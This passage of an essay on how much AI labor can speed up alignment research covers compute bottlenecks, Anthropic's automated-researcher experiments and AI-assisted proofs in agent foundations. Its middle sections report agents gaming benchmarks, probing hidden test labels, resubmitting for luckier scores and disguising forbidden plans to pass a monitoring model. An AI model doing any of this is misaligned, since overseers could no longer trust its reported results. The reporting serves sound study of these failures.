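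In the same research note, which it describes as rough, Forethought argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. AI researchers with plenty of labor could design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop them as soon as the answer was clear, whereas a washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent. Economists have also measured the elasticity in cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, but people apply it to changes of a thousandfold or more. Forethought's best guess for the elasticity in AI research is between 0.83 and 1, so compute would eventually limit progress, but only after labor had grown enormously.

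Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute from the behavior of AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make labor and compute easy to substitute.

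In a second version of the model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models, not just compute in general. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments. The two versions give different estimates because the price of compute fell sharply over the period, while the largest AI models grew so much that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

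Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate headcounts for researchers, pieced together some of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and assumed that every company spent one third as much compute on research as on training each year. The estimates would not be biased if the true ratio was different but constant, but if it changed a lot over time, both could be wrong, the second one badly. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

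The disagreement between the two versions is still useful for thinking about alignment, because only some agendas need near-frontier experiments. Researchers can make up for limited compute with careful thought when studying how a small model does arithmetic, but to learn whether the next generation of models will scheme, they may have to test models close to that generation.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Managers could answer these questions separately for each alignment agenda. The answers would be guesses, but they would be more relevant than company-wide data to dividing compute among alignment agendas.

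### Labor and experiments together

The table combines the share of labor that AI can do with the cost of experiments. The figures are illustrative and based on the assumptions that AI makes the labor it can do 20 times cheaper, that the remaining labor and the experiments cost the same as before, and that researchers do not change their methods.

| Project | Experiments and other non-labor costs | Share of labor AI can do | Times cheaper overall |
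|---|---|---|---|
| Large training experiments | 80% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Experiments on small or existing models | 20% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Theory, if agents can do little of it | 5% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Theory, if agents can do most of it | 5% | 90% | 5.3 |

Projects that run large training experiments gain less than theory does, even when agents can do only 30% of the theorist's work. With these numbers, an empirical project gains more than that theory project only if experiments make up less than about 68% of its costs. If agents become as useful to theorists as they are to experimenters, theory gains the most.

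The table leaves out checking and waiting, which will often favor empirical work, so it probably makes theory look somewhat better than it should. But it does show that agents' skill at writing code is not enough to make them more valuable to empirical agendas. The usual claim that they are more valuable there holds only if the advantages of empirical work (agents can do more of it, researchers can check it more easily, and it is easier to divide) outweigh the cost of its experiments. That seems likely for fine-tuning studies and interpretability on existing models, and much less likely for research that has to train large models from scratch.

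## What automated researchers have achieved on empirical alignment problems

AI labor probably helps alignment research most with cheap experiments on small models. Anthropic has tested agents on two problems of this kind, in which a computer could score every attempt. The agents did much better on both than the people Anthropic compared them with. The results were much worse when outside researchers gave agents questions without such a score.

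### Training a model with a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues turned the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people into one whose solutions researchers can score. A small language model, the teacher, replaces the human supervisor. It labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat replies, and gets many wrong. A larger model, the student, has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels.

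The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The researchers gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The copies shared a forum and a code store. The researchers also gave each copy a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The copies chose the ideas, ran the experiments and analyzed the results themselves.

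Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a set of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total. Model use and training cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent time.

This comparison favors the agents. The two people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and the agents worked the equivalent of 100 eight-hour days, compared with 14 for the humans. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Still, the gap is very large. One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student first on the examples the teacher is most confident about and then on all of them. Its PGR was 0.68, about three times the human score.

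Extra agents were much more useful when they tried different things. Nine agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human score. This looks like the duplication Trammell expects among copies of one model, although the researchers ran only one team of each kind.

To check that high scores didn't come from tricks that work only on one dataset, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to math and coding problems, retuning some settings but leaving the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's own guesses before training,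 which were much poorer on code than on math.

In the only test at production scale, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the problem was their own setup, which used only the simplest way of asking the model for its preferences. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so Anthropic may not have tried the best one on a production model.

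The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out the correct labels for individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

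Someone therefore still had to inspect the methods, even though Anthropic describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation. The researchers report that they understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to propose them.

### Ten alignment failures

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could fix ten familiar kinds of misbehavior, including deception, leaks of private information, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). The agents worked on small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

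Before each run, four agents wrote a shared survey of earlier research. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the same failure in parallel. Each agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring model checked the code for rule violations, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to all five agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. The rules forbade them to use benchmark data or copy answers from a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

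The score on each benchmark measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new training closes. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the score is 50%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that improve all of them. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

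Anthropic reports that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those methods also reduced almost every failure in Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke misbehavior and an AI judge rates the target's replies.

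The variety of benchmarks seems to have been important. When the researchers gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each improved on its own benchmark but, on average, barely changed the results on the others.

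The fixes for all ten failures also made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The researchers had rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or instruction-following, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised version drops "reliably", limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and adds "largely" to its statements that the methods preserve capability. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the agents worked only on failures that other people had already identified and learned to measure. Better scores on those measures do not by themselves show that a model is safer in use.

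### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average.

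The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to look better than the best of a handful even if the ideas are equally good. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is less surprising given that the researchers had no chance to find out what was going wrong.

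On deception, the size of the agents' advantage over human researchers depends on whether one compares averages or best methods. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. These two methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when nobody was pushing it to lie.

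The price difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each researcher received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the processors they used for training.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts and did no better in the end. This conflicts with the weak-to-strong experiment, where different starting points helped a lot. The jailbreak test was better replicated,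 with seven runs of each kind, but the problems differ enough that both results could be right.

Agents with access to the literature gained nothing from one more suggestion, but this does not show that they could do without human ideas. Every run began with a survey of human research, and for sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

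### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could align a more capable successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet worked on all ten failures at once, with Petri as the metric. It could create training data but could not propose new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, with about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

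This is impressive for so little data. But the comparison favors Sonnet, because it was optimizing for the Petri score directly, while Anthropic's training also has to address many problems the score doesn't measure. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would survive a lot of later reinforcement learning on other tasks. And Sonnet 5 is only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 (156 against 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI), so the result is weak evidence about how well models can align much more capable ones.

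Two other runs worked on ten failures at once, using open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, more than double the winner's 22, but the researchers had disqualified it because it made the model refuse harmless requests much more often. They had also added a check for incoherent answers, which a judge looking for harm would not penalize. These rules worked because someone had anticipated the problems before the run started.

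The research also took far more computing time with the larger models. Each of these runs gave twelve agents eight processors apiece for a week, or up to about 16,000 processor-hours. A standard run on a small model used about 75 processor-hours for training, spread over 150 half-hour sessions.

In the work that followed the weak-to-strong experiment, a monitoring model read the transcripts of all 1,601 of the agents' attempts, and a closer review confirmed cheating in only 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts. They had also made cheating harder by requiring agents to submit a trained model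 and withholding the test questions. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating so openly in their written reasoning.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues also used, two questions that it could not answer by raising a score. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did not see the papers, and the papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

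One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and processors for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

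Each agent began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting a change in the data, found none that worked well, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

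Feedback did not help much. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, so the problem was poor judgement. When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

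The personas agent produced one finding that its reviewers thought might be interesting. Training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly. A researcher might well want to follow that up, so the work had some value even though the paper failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They planned to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better. Still, the reviewers complained of hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, which would be serious faults in any paper.

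This failure is harder to compare with the success on the ten alignment failures because Chen and colleagues reported the best of about 150 attempts per alignment failure, while Kirgis and colleagues graded one paper per question. Agents might have produced an acceptable paper in 150 tries, but an expert needs days to review each one properly. The agents in the Anthropic study also began a fresh session for every attempt, which may have kept them from persisting with a bad idea. A better setup could therefore improve open-ended research somewhat, but someone or something would still have to recognize a good result.

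### Interpretability and evaluations

Agents have also begun working on interpretability, where some results have a score and others do not. In simpler automation, people decide which experiments to run and a language model analyzes the results, for instance by describing the text that activates a feature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies a more independent system, in which an agent designs its own experiments and refines its explanation as results come in. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies agents to finding features, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies them to explaining circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together.

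It is difficult to judge how well such agents perform. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* points out that their explanations are open-ended, can vary a lot from run to run, and often have no known right answer to compare with. Researchers can check whether an agent reproduces an explanation that people have already published, but the paper notes that this could, for example, penalize a good explanation that differs from the published one or reward an agent that merely remembers the published one from training.

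AI systems already do much of the routine work of evaluation. In the 32-billion-parameter run, Petri held 548 conversations with each model the agents submitted, so scoring 340 submissions took more than 186,000 conversations in a week, too many for people to conduct by hand. But Chen and colleagues still had to choose which failures to evaluate and decide what counted as a valid test. They inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it for the main experiments. They propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation, which would automate a more important part of the work.

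### From a score to an agenda

The Anthropic experiments are good evidence that AI labor can have a high return on an alignment problem with a suitable score, but they do not measure the return for a whole agenda. Anthropic chose a weak-to-strong problem because it suited automation, so the result is probably near the best case for scalable oversight.

The reported costs also leave out the time people spent preparing the experiments. By Amdahl's law, if building benchmarks and safeguards takes half of the human time on a project, agents that only search for methods can at most double its speed. The return improves if later projects can reuse the benchmarks and worsens if agents keep finding ways to exploit them.

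The best scores are also a poor measure of the marginal return. On prompt injection, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different places in the agents' ranking. The top-ranked method improved the Petri score by 6.6 points on a ten-point scale, and the median method improved it by 6.2. On deception, the median method did as well as the top-ranked one. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best attempt came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it. The researchers tested only four methods on each of the two failures, so they can't rule out slow but steady gains. But the pattern is what one would expect if agents quickly use up the easy improvements.

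None of these studies compares empirical work with conceptual work. Both questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were empirical, and the agents could run experiments, but they failed to choose good ones and to understand what the results meant. The clearest difference so far is therefore between empirical problems that have a score and empirical problems that do not. Agents may do badly at conceptual work for the same reason, but they were not tested on any in these studies.

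## What AI has contributed to agent foundations and other alignment theory

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares AI agents with people on agent foundations, or that measures how much faster a theorist works with AI. Most of the evidence is researchers' accounts of their own attempts. These accounts are useful because a theorist knows what she needed from a model and can usually tell whether she got it. But people rarely write up failed attempts, they misjudge how much time AI saves them, and the models change every few months. The best evidence comes from a case that produced a proof anyone can check by computer.

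### What theorists report

In 2024, models were much more useful for code than for theory. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that they helped him with programming, but that when he asked about technical safety work, "I just get garbage." He had mostly used versions of Claude older than Claude 3. When a model wrote junk code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked. When he tried to discuss the mathematical philosophy he works on, the models agreed with whatever he said and summarized his points back to him. If they attempted a structured argument, it was usually wrong.

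This puzzled Demski, because the two tasks look alike. A programmer turns a description in ordinary language into a program, and a mathematical philosopher turns one into a set of axioms. He considered two explanations, that models had seen far less mathematical philosophy than code in training and that the philosophy may be harder, but neither fully satisfied him. He also blamed the models' people-pleasing manner, which made them poor critics. In a footnote he suggested that he might be a worse programmer than he is a safety researcher, since models help beginners more than experts.

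Another likely reason is that a broken program often crashes or prints the wrong answer, while a set of axioms can miss the point and still look reasonable. Demski suggested connecting models to theorem provers, which would at least catch errors in proofs, and researchers have since done this.

Two years later, a colleague of the theorist David Lorell gave a more mixed report in an online discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. The two of them found that models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally a model could combine a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel, models were "almost always useless" and produced relevant-sounding sentences that made no sense. Lorell was trying to hand something to a model about once a day, so the poor results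 weren't due to a lack of attempts.

Coding had improved much more. The same discussion describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as dramatically speeding up the pair's programming, although it had mediocre taste and they would not let it run unsupervised on research code. It could write a simple empirical test that mostly covered what they had asked for. Even theorists do some of this work, such as checking a conjecture numerically before trying to prove it.

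The pair reached their "almost always useless" verdict before properly trying Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When someone asked about these models, the reply was that it was too early to judge, though both were definitely better at the things earlier models already did fairly well. The questioner had noticed no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

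### The natural latents conjecture

Lorell works with John Wentworth on natural latents, part of the natural abstractions agenda. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about the world but may use different concepts. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be translated into the other's. A natural latent is a kind of concept for which this is guaranteed.

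*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of a biased die rolled 2,000 times. An observer who doesn't know the bias can use the first 1,000 rolls to help predict the rest. Once she knows the bias, the first 1,000 rolls no longer help her predict the rest. She could also have worked out the bias approximately from either half of the rolls. The bias is a natural latent because it accounts for everything the two halves have in common and can be estimated from either half.

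Now suppose she flips an unrelated coin and records the result along with the bias. Her record still accounts for everything the two halves share, and one half of the rolls gives as much information about the record as both halves do. But no one could work out from the rolls how the coin landed. Wentworth and Lorell call a record like this a stochastic natural latent. They call a latent deterministic if either half of the data alone determines it.

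In this example it is easy to remove the noise by ignoring the coin. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is always possible, so that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. For two observations *X* and *Y*, they score a stochastic latent Λ by its total error:

I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)

The first term is the amount of information, in bits, that *X* and *Y* still give about each other once Λ is known. The other two are what each observation adds about Λ once the other is known. For a deterministic latent Γ, which is a function of *X* and *Y*, the total error is:

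I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)

The last two terms are the uncertainty that remains about Γ after seeing only *X* or only *Y*. The current version of the conjecture is that there is a fixed number *C* such that, whatever the probabilities of the observations, some Γ has a total error at most *C* times that of any Λ.

The size of *C* determines how useful the bound is. Suppose a stochastic latent has an error of 0.001 bits. If *C* is 2, some deterministic latent has an error of at most 0.002 bits. If *C* is 1,771, the bound is 1.771 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no answer can contain.

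### A proof written with AI

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They spent most of the next four months on the problem and then published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that a step was wrong. Lorell (2025) acknowledged the mistake in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* and repaired the step for a different measure of error, but this did not rescue the theorem. Gillen and Harwood then worked on the conjecture too, and Harwood posted some of their partial results in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*.

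Lorell published a new proof on August 11, 2026, after about a month of trying different ways to use frontier models to write one in Lean. It established the conjecture with *C* equal to 1,771. In the failed proof, *C* was about 9, and numerical experiments suggested that the true value was close to 2.

People had posed the conjecture and knew why they wanted it proved. The models seem to have done most of the proving, since Lorell said he had not gone through the proof's internals very carefully and did not offer a prose version. Another researcher had already written a separate Lean statement of the conjecture without AI, and showed that Lorell's proof, with a little extra code, also proves that version. This is strong evidence that the theorem checked in Lean was the one people cared about.

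Other people soon improved the result. One contributor used Claude Fable to lower *C* to 698, and a later contribution brought it to 96. Someone else showed that *C* must be at least 1.948, which ruled out Lorell's best guess of about 1.838. He also used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem from two observations to any number, and said he had looked over the statements and definitions and was happy with them. He then noticed that he had proved the result for a weaker kind of natural latent than he intended. Lean had correctly checked the proof, but it does not check whether a theorem is the one its user meant to prove. He later added the intended version.

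AI also helped refute a stronger conjecture. One participant disliked adding the three errors together, because a deterministic latent could then offset a larger error of one kind with a smaller error of another. He wanted a deterministic latent that left no more shared information between *X* and *Y* than the stochastic one did, and whose other two errors were at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another reader posted.

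The counterexample uses two coins, the second a noisy copy of the first. A stochastic latent reveals the first coin with probability, say, 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. It removes 1% of the information the coins share and incurs 1% of the penalty for revealing the first coin every time. A deterministic latent can't reveal a coin 1% of the time, so it must either reveal nothing, which removes none of the shared information, or incur at least the full penalty, which is 100 times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so no fixed multiple is large enough. The participant agreed that his version was false and said he was already looking at a weaker one.

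These are contributions to a problem that several capable people had failed to solve, and they go well beyond what the pair had reported about earlier models. But it is hard to estimate how much they sped up the work. Lorell got a valid proof in about a month, compared with four months for the invalid one, but he started with everything he and the others had learned from a year of failed attempts. Other people who gave the same problem to AI made no progress. One spent about two weeks prompting Fable and another week asking it to write up its proof formally, then gave up because the model had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times.

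It is also unclear how much the theorem has advanced the agenda. One person who had worked on it with AI described it as a fun challenge, but not particularly important to the study of natural abstractions compared with many other problems. The proof so far does little to explain why the theorem holds. Lorell said he had no idea why it was so ugly, and hoped a simpler one would give some insight. He also thought a proof with *C* close to its true value would reveal much more about the structure of the problem than one with *C* at 500.

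Other theorists are using AI for the mathematics too. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which treats self-sabotage as a game between a person's present and future selves, credits AI with substantial help on the math.

### AI's record in mathematics

The natural latents proof is much less surprising in light of what AI did elsewhere in mathematics in 2026. Many of the best-known results concern the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, did not know about, so AI could fairly have been described at that point as an improved search engine.

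By May 2026, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed since 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for a leading journal without hesitation. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved the result and used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture.

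Success rates are lower than the headlines suggest. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That is cheap if any solved problem will do, but a success rate this low is less useful to a theorist who needs one particular lemma.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The same article reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the claims about the most famous problems. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces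 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, some of which had problems with their statements or hypotheses as well as their proofs, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about those without a Lean proof. Others were more critical. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Even if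 nearly all the proofs turn out to be correct, mathematicians will have a lot of work to do before they can build on them.

### Who posed the problems

Erdős chose his own problems and was famously good at it, but some were ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone, human or AI, could solve it. The DeepMind team considered only problems that already had a statement in formal logic. First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that DeepMind's Aletheia agent attempted in February 2026, came from the active work of professional mathematicians, according to *Research Paper Summaries* (2026), a digest of new papers.

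Much of the research in agent foundations is the work needed before such a list can exist. Before a model could help them prove anything, Wentworth and Lorell had to come up with natural latents, decide how to measure their errors, and recognize that the relation between the two kinds of latent was worth settling.

Some signs suggest that models can pose questions too. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the problems it solved, because the problems are very specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, Infobae reports. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a case in particle physics where GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula and an internal OpenAI model proved it. When Claude Opus 5 refuted the stronger conjecture about natural latents, it proposed a replacement.

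None of this shows that AI can find the right question in a field still arguing about its basic concepts. A model can produce any number of precise questions that nobody has asked, but most won't be worth asking. The physics formula was a better kind of guess, but a proof could confirm it. To show the same ability in agent foundations, a model would have to propose a definition or problem that theorists then found useful in their own work, and there seems to be no documented example of this.

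### Thin literature

Demski's suspicion about training data is a separate reason to doubt that AI will do as well in agent foundations as it has in mathematics. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which are more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. Agent foundations has few researchers and a small literature, much of it in blog posts.

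*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) tested whether research agents do better on well-covered topics. It uses economics papers from a University of Zurich tournament in which a language model compares papers in pairs, and the results produce chess-style ratings. Zampa measured crowding by how closely each paper's abstract resembled its 100 nearest neighbors among about 1.7 million economics abstracts. Among 928 papers by AI agents, an increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with 45 more rating points, which on the usual chess scale would raise an even chance of winning to 56%.

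Among the 41 human papers, the same increase was associated with only 11 more points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zampa takes this as a hint that agents write better papers on familiar topics, and that the AI judge does not merely prefer those topics. The hint is weak because, with so few human papers, the margin of error runs from −34 to 56 points, so the effect could be as large for people as for agents. The effect on agents is also modest compared with the human papers' average lead of 480 points.

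The study covers empirical economics, where even little-studied topics have a far larger literature than anything in agent foundations. If the pattern extends to theory, AI agents should find agent foundations especially hard. But the natural latents case suggests a way around this. Little has been written about natural latents, but once Wentworth and Lorell had expressed their conjecture in terms of entropy and mutual information, models could probably draw on the much larger literature on information theory. A thin literature may therefore be less of an obstacle to proving a theorem than to formulating one.

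### Choosing definitions

The most direct evidence about agents and definitions comes from ordinary mathematics. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code write a Lean proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. (A "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof in Lean.) They wrote the statement themselves and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. The agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine active days, which they say would not have been possible a year earlier.

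One of the two, an expert in Lean, then reviewed the code as a possible contribution to a shared library. The agent had created 62 definitions, and only one was done properly. It resembled a construction already in the library, which the agent had probably imitated. Many of the others were too narrow. The agent defined one construction only for the kind of mathematical object it needed, whereas a human designer would have defined it in general and then specialized it. One definition just renamed the statement that one number is less than another.

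Agents then spent about two weeks responding to the review. They reorganized the files and generalized every theorem the reviewer had asked them to. When told to look for similar improvements on their own, they found almost none, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. This is one project with one reviewer, and the definitions were awkward to reuse, which is a different fault from capturing the wrong idea. Still, these agents had the whole existing library as a model of good definitions, whereas a theorist trying to define agency has no comparable examples to give an agent.

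Agents can also have trouble recognizing a wrong definition. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents translating a logic textbook into Lean. An agent left out the last condition of one long definition. It then repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the definition, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can trace such a problem to its source and restore the missing condition by checking the textbook. In agent foundations, where there is no textbook to check, a failed proof might also mean that the whole idea is mistaken.

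Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include Geoffrey Irving and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, is betting that theory will nevertheless make automation easier. It argues that theory provides better ways to judge which directions of automated research are promising, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". It plans to alternate between theory and experiment so that each can catch false progress in the other. Resolution announced its funding in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

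Resolution also concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are not yet as good as the best researchers at choosing which theorems to prove. It wants to organize its work around human research taste while collecting data that might teach models some of it. The plan seems sensible but is too new to have shown that it works.

Easier proofs could still help with definitions indirectly. Theorists often discover that a definition is bad by working out its consequences, and AI can now do some of that work. The two-coin counterexample, for instance, refuted a conjecture and showed why it failed. If AI could do this routinely, a theorist might test ten definitions in the time she now needs for one, although she would still have to think of them and judge whether any that passed were good.

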